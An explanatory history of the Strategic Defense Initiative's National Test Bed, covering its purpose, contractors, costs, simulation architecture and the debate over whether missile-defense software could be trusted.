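# The Strategic Defense Initiative's National Test Bed at Falcon Air Force Base

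## What was the National Test Bed, and why did missile defense need it?

The National Test Bed (NTB) was a U.S. network of computer simulation sites for testing designs for a defense against nuclear missiles. Its hub was the National Test Facility (NTF) at Falcon Air Force Station (later Falcon Air Force Base), about 20 miles east of Colorado Springs, Colorado. *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, Adams's 1990 thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, dates the first design studies to March 1986. Martin Marietta later won the contract to develop the network. According to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988), the NTB would eventually link widely separated experiment and simulation sites, with the NTF as their "central control, coordinating, and computing center."

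### The program and its first design

The National Test Bed (NTB) was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the research program that grew out of a speech by President Ronald Reagan on March 23, 1983. Reagan called for a defense that would make nuclear ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete." In April 1984 the Pentagon chartered the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) to run the program. Congress's auditing agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), traced what followed in *Stable Design and Adequate Testing Must Precede Decision to Deploy* (1990).

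In 1987 SDIO chose to develop the defense, called the Strategic Defense System, in phases. Phase I would rely on existing technology and stop only part of a large Soviet attack; SDIO kept the exact share secret. Lasers and particle beams would come later. The argument for a partial defense was that Soviet planners would be less willing to attack if they could not predict how many warheads would get through. On September 17, 1987, the Secretary of Defense moved Phase I into "demonstration and validation," the acquisition stage in which a program has to show that its concept is feasible. The next stage is full-scale development, when engineers design, build and test the weapon for production.

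The Phase I design that the Pentagon's acquisition board approved in 1988 had seven main parts, or elements.

| Element | Location | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Boost Surveillance and Tracking System | Orbit | Detect launches and track rising missiles |
| Space Surveillance and Tracking System | Orbit | Track warheads and satellites |
| Ground Surveillance and Tracking System | Ground | Track warheads and decoys and tell them apart |
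| Ground-Based Radar | Ground | Track warheads and decoys and tell them apart |
| Space-Based Interceptor | Orbit | Destroy missiles and warheads by collision |
| Ground-Based Interceptor | Ground | Destroy warheads before they reenter the atmosphere |
| Command Center | Ground | Support human decisions, communications and guidance of the whole system |

SDIO changed this architecture (the choice of elements and how they divide the work) in January 1990, when it added orbiting interceptors called Brilliant Pebbles. Most system-level testing until then had assumed the seven elements above.

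The elements depended heavily on one another. Under the 1988 design, the two satellite sensors had to combine their tracking data before the Space-Based Interceptor could aim, and the same data helped radars and interceptors on the ground find their targets. Battle management is the computing that tracks targets, assigns weapons to them and judges the results during an attack. The Pentagon abbreviated battle management and command, control and communications as BM/C3. *SDI* (1988), from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, called the software "the glue bonding the components together into a fighting system."

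### An attack from launch to impact

The Office of Technology Assessment followed an imaginary Soviet attack step by step. Its scenario assumed a more advanced defense than Phase I, but the basic tasks of battle management were the same.

The best time to strike a missile is during the boost phase, while its rocket motors burn, which lasts from tens of seconds to several minutes. Computer scientists advising SDIO gave three reasons in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985): the missile is large and fragile, its exhaust is easy to detect, and it still carries all of its warheads, typically about ten. Infrared telescopes in orbit would detect the hot exhaust and start a "track file," a running record of the target's motion. Computers would then work out which orbiting interceptors were within range, match each interceptor to a missile, load the target's position and fire. All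 this had to happen so fast that the firing rule might have to be written into the software in advance. In a hypothetical rule from the Office of Technology Assessment, three launches within a minute would put the computers on alert, and they would order interceptors to fire when they detected a fourth.

In the post-boost phase, which takes from tens of seconds to tens of minutes, the missile releases a small maneuvering vehicle called a bus. The bus releases its warheads one by one, each on a slightly different path, and may release decoys along with them, so the number of targets grows with each release. To reach a bus before it had released all its warheads and decoys, an interceptor would have to leave its carrier satellite while the booster was still burning, so the computers would have to predict the path of a vehicle that had not yet separated. Sensors might also observe how the bus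 recoiled at each release, which could help tell warheads from decoys.

Midcourse is the long coast through space, which lasts about 20 to 30 minutes for a missile fired from another continent. Launching from a submarine close to the coast can shorten it to almost nothing. The main difficulty in this phase is discrimination, or telling warheads from decoys that may look nearly identical to every sensor. Tracking is also hard, because an interceptor has to fly to where its target will be. In an example from the Office of Technology Assessment, an interceptor traveling 8 kilometers per second needs 250 seconds to cover 2,000 kilometers, and a warhead moves 1,750 kilometers in that time. Targets also pass from one satellite's view into another's, so the computers have to work out which measurements belong to the same object.

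The terminal phase begins when the warheads reenter the atmosphere and lasts 30 to 60 seconds. Air drag finally separates heavy warheads from light decoys. The 1988 Phase I design had no weapon for this phase, since its ground-based interceptors were meant to hit their targets in space.

Missiles launched at different times would be in different phases of flight, so the defense would have to fight in several phases at once while protecting its own satellites. Every missile that survived the boost phase could also add ten warheads and many decoys to the midcourse workload, so a poor early result might overwhelm the weapons and computers assigned to later phases.

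According to GAO, a missile defense would have to handle thousands of missiles and track hundreds of thousands of objects, completing every step in about 35 minutes or less. Nuclear explosions, attacks on its satellites and enemy jamming would continue throughout. People could do little at that speed. The designs that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed left them four decisions: putting the system on alert, releasing weapons, switching to backup algorithms, and choosing among preset tactics for the terminal phase. The decision to release weapons against rising missiles would have to come within a few minutes of launch.

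### Why no one could test the real system

The most obvious obstacle was that nobody could rehearse a full-scale attack. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that, with changes to existing treaties, the United States could test a small group of orbiting interceptors against a few missiles launched from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. But such a test would not reproduce a surprise launch of hundreds or thousands of missiles, combined with attacks on the defense itself.

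The Eastport Study Group found that small tests are a better guide to how a missile attack would perform than to how a defense would. Nobody had ever tested a full nuclear attack, but governments still trusted their offensive missiles, which work independently. If one type hits its target in 16 of 20 trials, planners can apply that rate to the whole force, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's. A defense depends on coordinated computer systems, which can run perfectly under light loads and then break down under heavy ones. Stopping three missiles is therefore weak evidence that a defense could stop three thousand, because delays and faults can combine under the heavier load in ways that no programmer foresaw.

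The argument is persuasive, but its strength depends on how the defense is designed. A small test reveals more about the whole defense when the parts rely less on one another, which is partly why the group urged SDIO to consider looser architectures. The Phase I design of 1988 was tightly linked, so the problem largely remained.

Two treaties narrowed the options further. Infrared sensors would have to work against a sky disturbed by nuclear explosions, but the United States could not legally recreate those conditions because the Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union allowed research on missile defense but restricted the development, testing and deployment of launchers, interceptors and radars.

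The extent of the 1972 treaty's restrictions was disputed. In late 1985 the Reagan administration announced a broad reading, under which the United States could develop and test defenses based on newer technologies. The narrow reading ruled out realistic tests of anything except fixed, land-based systems, so it most affected the elements that Phase I would put in orbit. In *Weighing the Evidence*, the Heritage Foundation, a think tank that favored the broad reading, blamed the narrow one for preventing scientists from building on SDI's early successes.

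Simulation offered a way to proceed under either reading of the treaty. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization counted conceptual design and laboratory testing as research, which the treaty permitted. In 1988 the organization told Congress that all the tests, simulations and analyses it planned for the demonstration and validation stage complied with the treaty.

### What SDIO wanted from the test bed

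In the simulations SDIO had in mind, software models would stand in for the sensors and weapons, and another program would generate an attack, from launch to impact, for them to respond to. Prototypes could later replace some of the models.

Existing simulations were far too small for this. In late 1986, researchers at the Army's Strategic Defense Command finished a set of midcourse battle simulations that had taken 15 months to develop and ran on six linked computers. The largest attack they simulated had 1,000 objects and took seven hours to run. The attack SDIO feared would involve hundreds of times as many objects and last about half an hour. The Office of Technology Assessment said that lack of computing power was the main constraint and that the NTB would not be able to simulate a full battle at first either.

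SDIO intended engineers to use the NTB to compare architectures before the government committed to one. They would also use it to evaluate individual technologies as parts of a complete defense, because a better sensor is little help if the communications network cannot carry its data or no interceptor can arrive in time. SDIO would use the NTB to direct tests involving several elements at once. An adjunct, the Allied Test Bed, would serve similar purposes for defenses against shorter-range missiles in regional wars.

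The overall mission was to support the President's decision, due in 1993, on whether to deploy Phase I, delay it or cancel it. The Pentagon would decide on full-scale development in 1994 or 1995. GAO pointed out that this reversed the usual order, in which a decision to deploy comes after full-scale development and can draw on its test results. A President who chose deployment in 1993 would have had to rely heavily on simulation for a system that SDIO expected to cost between $69.6 billion and $87 billion.

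According to GAO's summary, Public Law 99-145 also barred any part of a Strategic Defense System from going into service unless the President certified to Congress that the system could survive, meaning that it would stay effective enough during a war to carry out its mission. SDIO had similar criteria. It wanted a defense that could destroy a militarily useful share of an attack, keep working after losing some of its parts, and cost less to maintain than an enemy would have to spend to defeat it. The first two criteria concerned how the system would perform in a nuclear war, so the evidence for meeting them would have to come largely from models.

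Danny Cohen, the computer scientist who chaired the Eastport Study Group, addressed the software side of the problem in a 1986 memo on the NTB. According to Adams's summary, Cohen wanted simulation to be the network's single central component, used for both design and testing, and he set out two questions to answer with it.

Cohen's first question was whether BM/C3 software could be reliable enough, an unusually demanding standard because it would have to work the first time it was used in battle. The second was whether the strategies written into the software could cope with the diversity of possible attacks. The Soviet Union would choose the number of missiles, their timing, the mix of decoys and the order in which to strike at the defense, so success against one simulated attack would not show that the strategies could handle others. Even software with no programming errors could fail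 if its strategy was bad.

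## Who built it, what did it cost, and what became of it?

SDIO began acquiring the NTB in February 1986, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). It had several companies compete on design studies before hiring one of them to build the network. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1986 that SDIO had chosen four companies in late March: TRW, Rockwell, Martin Marietta and Boeing, each leading a large team of subcontractors. Martin Marietta and Rockwell later completed the preliminary design, according to Adams.

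### The Air Force's part

SDIO and the Air Force put the Electronic Systems Division in charge of designing and building the NTB. The division, at Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, developed radar, communications and command systems for the Air Force. It also set up and ran the joint program office that managed the NTB.

The division already handled most of the Air Force's research on SDI battle management and had built some small simulations of its own. Three or four people had written the software in nine months to a year, and the first version pitted one American interceptor satellite against six Soviet missile fields. The division's research arm, the Rome Air Development Center in New York, had also built a development model of a "gateway" for computer networks. The gateway checked the security classification of data leaving a computer and sent the data only to authorized recipients.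 A network that joined the classified computers of several military services would need a similar device.

Air & Space Forces Magazine described 1986 plans for a central facility of up to 300,000 square feet, with as many as 1,000 employees, to be operating by 1989. SDIO had not yet picked a site, though Colorado Springs was a likely one.

Colonel William F. Flanagan, the division's deputy for development plans, called the NTB "the wind tunnel for SDI." Flanagan said the military services and other agencies would write and debug simulations of their own systems, then submit them to the central facility, which would test them together. Much of the prime contractor's job would therefore be to make other organizations' models work with one another.

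### The contract and the delays

SDIO and the Electronic Systems Division awarded Martin Marietta's team $508 million to develop and operate the NTB for five years (Aviation Week, February 1, 1988). The five years would have ended in early 1993, the year of the planned deployment decision.

In its April 1988 report, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) told Congress that integration work would begin in the Consolidated Space Operations Center, an Air Force satellite-control center already at Falcon, and stay there until the National Test Facility was ready in mid-1989. The joint program office had by then moved to Falcon. SDIO would use existing government and contractor facilities around the country for early analysis, and it expected to have a first videoconferencing network that April.

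SDIO was also about to hire an industry team, under a separate contract, to engineer Phase I as a whole and make its elements work together. That team would use the NTF as its main test facility, so a late opening would affect both the test bed and the design of the defense.

Two months after SDIO's report, GAO told Congress that the acquisition had "not proceeded as planned." GAO listed delays in five areas:

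- the award of the contract for the final phase
- construction of the NTF
- the early analysis capability
- access to computers
- hiring

Until the NTF opened, SDIO depended on borrowed space and other organizations' computers for its first results, and it needed to hire people to run them.

The building's completion date kept slipping after GAO's report. By June 1990 it had moved from mid-1989 to fiscal year 1990 (October 1989 through September 1990), according to Adams. That put the NTF between about three months and more than a year behind the 1988 schedule. If the building was finished in September 1990, SDIO would have had roughly three years to use it before the President's decision.

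GAO had already criticized the management of Systems Analysis and Battle Management, the larger program that included the NTB. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1987) reported that poor planning had led SDIO to end some research contracts before the contractors finished the work. Planned research worth 47 percent of the program's dollar value lacked SDIO's approval. SDIO had also made little progress in fitting its battle management designs to its designs for the whole defense. This last problem bore directly on the NTB, since engineers cannot finish a simulation of a system whose design is unsettled. But the findings covered many projects and do not by themselves explain why the NTB ran late.

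Long delays were common elsewhere in SDI. Conahan (1991), in *Strategic Defense Initiative Program*, gave Congress the example of the Space Surveillance and Tracking System, one of Phase I's satellite sensors. SDIO had planned to spend one year and $12 million defining the system's concept, but the work took three years and $65 million and ended in another study. The NTB's slippage looks fairly ordinary by comparison, although the fixed date of the deployment decision made lost time harder to recover.

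### What it cost

In June 1988 SDIO estimated that acquiring the NTB would cost more than $900 million through fiscal year 1993, nearly $400 million more than the value of Martin Marietta's contract. The estimate covered the whole acquisition, including the two years before the contract began, so some of the difference must have gone to the competing design studies. Construction and work at other sites probably account for much of the rest.

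Both figures were forecasts. The closest figure for money that Congress actually provided comes from Conahan, a senior GAO official who testified on SDI's first seven years. SDIO received $20.9 billion for research and development from fiscal 1985 through fiscal 1991, and $2.7 billion of it, or 13 percent, went to systems analysis and battle management. The $2.7 billion paid for the NTB along with architecture studies, engineering support from federally funded research centers, BM/C3 experiments and test beds for regional missile defense, so it is only an upper limit on the NTB's share of the research money. It may also exclude the NTF building, because SDIO received a separate $218.7 million for military construction across all its projects.

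In 1986, Air & Space Forces Magazine gave a much higher figure, reporting that SDIO had budgeted $462 million for the test bed in fiscal 1987 alone. That is hard to believe, because it is about half of the 1988 estimate for the entire acquisition and more than the roughly $390 million a year that the whole systems analysis and battle management category averaged. The magazine probably attributed the category's budget to its best-known project. Some officials at the time expected the NTB to grow into a multibillion-dollar program, but the 1988 estimate was well below that.

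The 1988 estimate is also a weak guide to what SDIO later spent. From fiscal 1985 through 1991, Congress gave SDIO an average of 31 percent less than the administration requested, and the gap had widened to 36 percent by 1991. Conahan said that SDIO kept starting projects on optimistic budgets and then cutting them back, which wasted effort and raised risks. GAO could tell Congress where SDI's money had gone but lacked the information to judge what the spending had produced.

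### Martin Marietta's other SDI contracts

Martin Marietta was also developing weapons for the defense that the NTB would simulate. In June 1987, eight months before the NTB award, the Pentagon hired two teams to build and flight-test prototypes of the Space-Based Interceptor, the orbiting weapon in Phase I. Martin Marietta led one team and Rockwell the other, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$507 million in 'Star Wars' contracts were signed* (1987). The two teams' contracts totaled $507 million.

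The two companies that SDIO had chosen for the NTB's preliminary design thus also led the two interceptor teams. Whichever won the test bed would have had a stake in one of the main weapons it simulated. TRW, one of the four original competitors for the NTB, was a subcontractor on Martin Marietta's interceptor team.

The two projects were also technically connected. The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization planned to test the interceptor's space platform with a simulator that would predict the weapon's overall performance. The NTB would then use the simulator's output to work out how battle management data should flow through the defense.

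In December 1988 Martin Marietta won another large SDI contract, worth $347 million over 30 months. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that it was for the third phase of Zenith Star, a seven-year project to find out whether lasers in orbit could destroy missiles in flight. The company was to produce a blueprint for a space experiment planned for spring 1994. Lasers were not part of Phase I, but SDIO also intended to use the NTB to evaluate later additions to the defense.

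Martin Marietta lost other SDI business despite its position at the test bed. SDIO replaced the Space-Based Interceptor with Brilliant Pebbles in 1990, and by the end of fiscal 1991 it had budgeted $675 million for the abandoned design. In December 1992 Martin Marietta's team also lost its place in the competition for Brilliant Eyes, a network of missile-tracking satellites. The Los Angeles Times (1992) called this loss a "stunning setback" for the company's space operations in Denver.

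### After Phase I

SDIO replaced the Phase I architecture in 1991, while Martin Marietta's five-year contract was still running. The new architecture, Global Protection Against Limited Strikes (GPALS), was meant to defend against accidental or unauthorized Soviet launches and attacks by smaller powers. It had three parts: defenses against shorter-range missiles in regional wars, ground-based defenses for the United States, and weapons and sensors in space. SDIO estimated that GPALS would cost $41 billion to acquire, in fiscal 1988 dollars, and hoped to deploy it by the end of the decade.

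The government also postponed the President's 1993 decision on deployment. The NTB had now lost both the design it had been simulating and the deadline that had shaped its schedule. Conahan saw the delay as an opportunity for SDIO to settle on a design and test it thoroughly before the decision on full-scale development.

In May 1993, President Bill Clinton's Secretary of Defense declared the "Star Wars era" over and renamed SDIO the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. According to GAO (1993), SDI had by then cost more than $30 billion. The new organization put regional defense first and defense of the United States second, and it reduced Brilliant Pebbles from a weapon under acquisition to a technology project. In the original test bed, regional defense had been secondary and was handled by an adjunct, the Allied Test Bed.

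The facility at Falcon survived these changes. By January 1997 it was the Joint National Test Facility, and Aviation Week's *Air Force* recorded a one-year contract of about $21.9 million with Lockheed Martin to operate and maintain it. The government would reimburse the company's costs and add a fee that depended on performance. The annual sum was about a fifth of the yearly average under the 1988 contract, without adjusting for inflation, but the earlier contract had also paid for developing the network.

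Martin Marietta, the original contractor, merged with Lockheed in March 1995 to form Lockheed Martin (Aldridge 1998, *Lockheed Martin Missiles & Space*). The 1997 contract, however, went to the company's operation in Sunnyvale, California, where Lockheed had based its missile and space business before the merger.

The facility later became the Joint National Integration Center and is now the Missile Defense Integration and Operations Center. It belongs to the Missile Defense Agency, the successor to the Ballistic Missile Defense Organization. Falcon Air Force Base is now Schriever Space Force Base.

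## How did it simulate a missile attack and the defense?

Satellite and ground links connected the NTF to Army, Navy, Air Force and national laboratory sites, according to the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *1990 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1990). The plans Adams described that year included links to Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and to Kirtland Air Force Base and White Sands in New Mexico.

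But a data link does not make two simulations compatible. In mid-1990, separate simulation work was going on at Hanscom Air Force Base, the Army's Strategic Defense Command in Alabama and the NTF. Adams considered the lack of interfaces between such facilities a major obstacle.

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's (SDIO) *1991 Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* listed what the test bed achieved in 1990. SDIO set up a supercomputer center at the NTF and a model for generating simulated attacks. The NTB also distributed "threat tapes," which presumably let different groups test their designs against the same attack. An existing simulation of the whole defense reached revision 2.3, which added Brilliant Pebbles and more detailed tracking calculations. Programmers finished adding models of the individual elements to a newer "Level 1" simulation and tested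 its first build. The NTF also hosted war games for U.S. Space Command, which had written the concept of operations for the defense.

### From rough models to real equipment

In 1988 the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization told Congress that the NTB's simulations would improve in stages. The earliest would have medium fidelity and would not run in real time, so a computer might need hours to simulate minutes of battle. That speed is acceptable for comparing designs but too slow for connecting a real radar or command console, which operates in real time.

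At this stage SDIO would check results by comparing them with predicted outcomes, using engineering judgment and working through a limited number of calculations by hand. Such checks can catch a mistake in an orbit or a formula, but they are much weaker at catching errors that appear only when thousands of objects interact.

SDIO would then improve the models and compare them with ground and flight tests of "surrogate elements," equipment that stood in for the unfinished sensors and weapons. In the last stage, the simulations would run in real time at high fidelity and include actual hardware and software.

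The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization planned to evaluate the Ground-Based Radar through both live tests and simulation. It intended to test an experimental version at Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific in fiscal 1993 to measure how well the radar tracked objects and told warheads from decoys. Simulations on the NTB would cover its performance under jamming and near nuclear explosions, which the live tests could not reproduce. The model would therefore have to extrapolate from results obtained under ordinary conditions.

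The Eastport Study Group had recommended stricter checks in 1985. It wanted at least one independent party to both verify and validate every component. Verification, as the group defined it, establishes that a simulation's code is correct and meets its specification, while validation establishes that the simulation matches the real system.

The group also thought different jobs required different speeds. Detailed simulators for designing a sensor or weapon might run hundreds or thousands of times slower than real time. A simulator connected to real equipment would have to keep pace with it. Simulators for comparing battle strategies could run much faster than real time so that analysts could try many battles. These differences made it impractical to mix levels of detail freely in one simulation, so programmers would need a simplified model of each component for each level.

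### Five test beds

SDIO originally planned one simulation framework that could accept both software models and prototypes. In 1988 it created the Stellar Task Force to work out how to develop the framework. The task force supported the goal but concluded that starting with a single test environment would be too complex, according to GAO. It recommended several test beds, each for a different part of the problem.

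| Test bed | Planned use |
|---|---|
| Surveillance and Tracking Test Bed | Measure the accuracy, speed, robustness and computing needs of tracking and discrimination |
| Communications Network Test Bed | Test how the network operated, how operators managed it and whether it was secure |
| Pilot Command Center | Test the command structure and both fixed and mobile command posts, with some actual hardware |
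| Gaming Test Bed | Try out command procedures and decision aids with the people who would use them |
| System Simulator | Test the whole defense against an attack, from launch to impact |

Detailed results from each test bed would go into the System Simulator's databases. For example, the communications test bed might measure how long messages took on a crowded network. The System Simulator could then apply those delays without reproducing every step of every transmission.

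This made the problem manageable, but it could hide interactions between the parts. The number of messages depends on how many objects the sensors are tracking, which depends on how many missiles the defense has already destroyed. A fixed table of delays would not reflect that connection, so the System Simulator would need delays that changed as the battle progressed.

Four major simulations were in development by May 1990. The Pilot Command Center and the Communications Network Test Bed ran in real time, while the System Test Bed and the Integrated Surveillance Test Bed did not. The latter two were apparently new names for the System Simulator and the tracking test bed. Real time mattered most for the command center because that simulation involved people. Its first version, planned for fiscal 1990, dealt with how commanders would confirm an attack, assess it, choose a response and control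 the sensors and weapons. Versions planned for the next two years would add experiments in managing sensors and controlling the whole system.

SDIO was also developing experimental versions of the battle management software. The Army was responsible for a ground-based version and the Air Force for a space-based one. SDIO planned three more, for the communications network, the command center and the complete chain, and intended to integrate all five through the NTB. It was also building tools to convert a written description of an architecture directly into a simulation, which would make comparing designs faster.

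### One missile through the 1988 design

One part of the simulation had to keep a true record of the attack, including the position of every object. The Eastport Study Group called this record the "battlefield map." Each sensor model would receive only a partial and distorted version of it, determined by each object's distance, signature and angle of view.

GAO's outline of the 1988 design and SDIO's descriptions of the elements imply roughly the following exchanges between the software models:

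| Model | Must receive | Must send |
|---|---|---|
| Boost Surveillance and Tracking System | The missile's exhaust signature and position, as the sensor would see them | A launch alert to commanders and the missile's track to the second satellite system |
| Space Surveillance and Tracking System | That track, plus its own observations | Data for an interception to the Space-Based Interceptor, and tracks to the ground elements |
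| Command Center | Alerts, tracks and human decisions | Permission to fire and target assignments |
| Space-Based Interceptor | An assigned target and its predicted path | The interceptor's path and whether it hit |
| Ground Surveillance and Tracking System and Ground-Based Radar | Tracks from space, plus their own observations of warheads and decoys | Updated tracks and judgments about which objects are warheads |
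| Ground-Based Interceptor | A target handed over by the Command Center | The interceptor's path and whether it hit |

If the Space-Based Interceptor hits the missile before it releases anything, the simulation removes one object and the engagement ends. If it misses, the simulation replaces the missile with a bus, then with ten warheads and any decoys. The satellites pass their tracks to the ground, where sensors try to pick out the warheads, and the Command Center assigns Ground-Based Interceptors to them.

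A realistic simulation has to keep the true state of the battle separate from the defense's estimate of it, so the battle management model should not receive the result of a shot directly from the attack model. Three of the sensor systems were meant to assess whether a target had been destroyed, and they could be wrong. If a sensor wrongly reported a kill, the defense might stop shooting at a live warhead.

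### How much central control?

Adams reported an estimate of 20.5 million lines of code for the defense software in the 1988 design, excluding the simulations. The Command Center accounted for 14.5 million lines, or 71 percent, the Space-Based Interceptor for 2.8 million, and the other five elements for the remaining 3.2 million.

Other estimates were far higher. GAO cited a range of 40 million to 100 million lines, whereas a 1983 Pentagon study had estimated 10 million. The estimates may differ partly because the lines were counted in different ways, but SDIO had also not decided what the software had to do. Twelve prime contractors were working on Phase I, and their programs would have to work together however long they were.

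Adams compared two basic ways of organizing battle management. In a centralized design, processors in one place share a common memory and supply information to every sensor and weapon at once. Adams thought recovery from errors would be virtually impossible in such a system. In a decentralized design, local battle managers control the fighting. Regional managers handle targets that cross between areas and resolve competing demands for weapons. A global manager sets the strategy and communicates with the human commanders. A layered version has a separate manager for each phase of the attack, which passes surviving targets to the next manager.

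The Eastport Study Group preferred decentralization. It pointed out that targets move slowly compared with radio signals, so decisions covering a larger area can wait longer. A weapon also has no immediate use for details about missiles it cannot reach. Sensors and weapons within a few hundred kilometers of one another might need to exchange tracking data about every hundredth of a second, while the next level up would need only a summary, perhaps once a second.

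The group's main evidence was a preliminary analysis of the boost phase, backed by simulations. If each weapon platform chose targets using only local data, the defense would need about 20 percent more shots than under perfect coordination to destroy the same number of missiles. The group thought the extra interceptors were worth the money because excessively complicated software might never work.

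It also expected a decentralized defense to survive damage better. If radiation from a nuclear explosion erased one platform's data, the others could keep fighting while that platform rebuilt its records from new observations. Different manufacturers could supply different platforms, so the platforms would be less likely to all have the same flaw. Commanders could still deny each group of weapons permission to fire.

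The 20 percent figure applied only to choosing targets during boost. The group accepted that some wider coordination was valuable in midcourse, where the defense could keep too many warheads from reaching the same area at once. It acknowledged that this coordination would be hard to test directly and would have to be tested by simulation, so decentralization reduced the NTB's task but did not eliminate it.

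SDIO told Congress in 1988 that its battle management concept had many of the features the group considered necessary. However, GAO described that year's design as centralizing command and control information on the ground. The software estimate fits GAO's description better, since the Command Center accounted for more than twice as much code as all the other elements combined.

### The case against a single simulation facility

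The Eastport Study Group also thought simulating the defense was too important to leave to the NTB alone. Separate teams could compare results and find one another's mistakes. The group expected a central facility to become classified, restrict access and narrow its focus, which would make its results less convincing to outsiders. It wanted universities and other research groups to take part.

The proposed simulators would work with the NTB over a computer network. They would share standard interfaces, so that one could replace another or two could run together. The group also wanted them to use the same models, which would have made results easier to compare but weakened the cross-check, because a mistake in a shared model of a decoy, for example, could produce the same wrong result in every simulator.

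The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization adopted the idea of a network but not the group's view of the hub. In 1990 it told Congress that it had centralized the National Test Bed's capabilities to provide "a single integrated capability" for the whole program.

### Adding a new weapon to a simulation

SDIO paid for some simulation work outside the NTB. One project built a simulator at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, where the Eastport group's chairman, Danny Cohen, worked. Another member of the group, David Mizell, helped build it. *On the Design of ISI's Initial Prototype SDI Architecture Simulator* (Mizell, Tung and colleagues, 1988) describes a program of about 6,000 lines that ran on a VAX 8650 computer. It was a research prototype for comparing architectures and was not meant to be realistic in detail.

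The program kept a list of future events, such as a missile launch or the arrival of a message, in order of time. It took the earliest event, calculated its consequences and added any new events to the list. It repeated this until the list was empty. A platform's battle management program stayed inactive until an event required a response.

Each platform's sensors, weapons and communications were separate "technology modules." A battle management program could get data about the outside world, or affect that world, only through these modules. Users could therefore change a defense design without rewriting the simulation of the attack.

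Carter and Mizell (1989), in *ISI's SDI Architecture Simulator*, tested this approach by adding a module for a small rocket that destroyed missiles by colliding with them. The original program had only an idealized laser, which reached its target almost instantly. The rocket's flight time changed the battle management problem, because a platform might have to either fire again or hold fire before the result of the first shot was available.

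An interception worked as follows:

1. The battle management program asked the module for the best launch time and the probability of a kill.
2. It ordered a launch, which the simulator added to the list of events.
3. At launch, the simulator calculated when the rocket would reach the missile and added an interception at that time.
4. At the interception, it compared the probability of a kill, which fell as the flight time increased, with a random number.
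5. If the shot succeeded, the simulator destroyed the missile and notified any sensors that had it in view.

The programmers added new functions and data structures in several parts of the simulator but did not have to replace any existing code. They did modify the sample battle management programs to fire rockets instead of lasers. The result supports the modular approach on a small scale, where one team controlled all the software, but the NTB had to combine models from several military services and many contractors.

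Carter and Mizell also warned that making a module more detailed could change what information the battle management program needed about it. Too little information would make the program use the weapon badly, while too much might let its programmers exploit quirks of the model that a real weapon would not have. Their solution was to provide helper functions that returned useful answers, such as the best launch time, while hiding the calculations.

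Most of their test runs pitted 2,000 weapon platforms against 1,000 missiles launched almost simultaneously from seven bases. Each run took just over an hour of processor time, longer than an intercontinental missile's flight, even though the models were very simple. The simulated sensors made no errors, and the communications model ignored jamming and nuclear effects.

Carter and Mizell were surprised that the defense destroyed 64 percent of the missiles when its northernmost coverage lay slightly south of the bases, but only 54 percent when some of the coverage passed north of them. They did not determine the cause, which could have been the geometry of the orbits or a simplification in the model.

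## Could its simulations show that the defense would work?

On June 28, 1985, the software engineer David Parnas resigned from the Eastport Study Group, SDIO's panel on battle management computing. He had done research for more than 20 years, including work on software for military aircraft, and did not object to defense projects in general. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), he published the eight short essays he had submitted with his resignation, in which he argued that nobody could ever have good reason to trust the software for a missile defense.

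### Parnas's case against the software

Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. In an analog circuit, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so an engineer who tests it at several settings can infer what happens between them. Engineers can't make that inference about software, because one changed digit can send a program down a different path. Testing every possibility is also impractical. The Office of Technology Assessment cited a calculation by the computer scientist John Shore that checking every addition on an eight-digit calculator, at one per second, would take about 1.3 billion years.

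In practice, programmers make software reliable by using it under real conditions and fixing what goes wrong. Parnas described helicopters carrying programmers out to Navy ships and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. A missile defense would get no such use before its only battle, which would be too short for repairs.

Engineers can design software to keep working after a fault. But Parnas had seen this succeed only when they could predict the likely faults from experience, the faults were rare and unrelated, the computers had capacity to spare, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. He thought missile defense met none of these conditions.

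He also doubted that artificial intelligence would help. He was worried about rule-based programs, or "expert systems," which programmers build by asking specialists for their rules of thumb and turning the answers into code. Such rules tended to be inconsistent and incomplete. Developers added a new one whenever a case went wrong, so nobody could predict when the program would next fail. Missile defense also had no specialists to ask, since no human could reliably tell warheads from decoys in flight. These objections apply to the hand-written rules of 1985, but not necessarily to other methods.

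Mathematical proof was another possible alternative to testing. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. Better tools could extend proofs to longer programs, but the more basic problem was that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Nobody could write a trustworthy specification for fighting weapons and decoys that the Soviet Union might change on the day of battle.

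Like Parnas, *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985, warned that reliable software for missile defense might be impossible.

### The risk of catastrophic failure

In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, whose advisory panel included Parnas and engineers from several defense contractors, reached a more cautious conclusion. It saw a "significant probability," meaning one large enough to take seriously, that the defense would fail catastrophically in its first real battle. It defined a catastrophic failure as a fall to 10 percent or less of expected performance, so that a defense designed to destroy 10,000 warheads would stop no more than 1,000. It admitted that this threshold was arbitrary. The office based its judgment on experience with other large systems and did not calculate a probability.

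One of those systems was the long-distance telephone network, which SDI's supporters often cited as proof that huge programs could be dependable. Designers of AT&T's switching systems told Congress that their software had about one error per thousand lines when it first went into service, despite rigorous testing. But a telephone company can route calls around a failed switching center while it makes repairs. At the same error rate, the 20.5 million lines that Adams reported for the 1988 defense design would start with about 20,000 errors. Most might be harmless, and Parnas considered error counts a distraction from the question of whether any serious errors remained.

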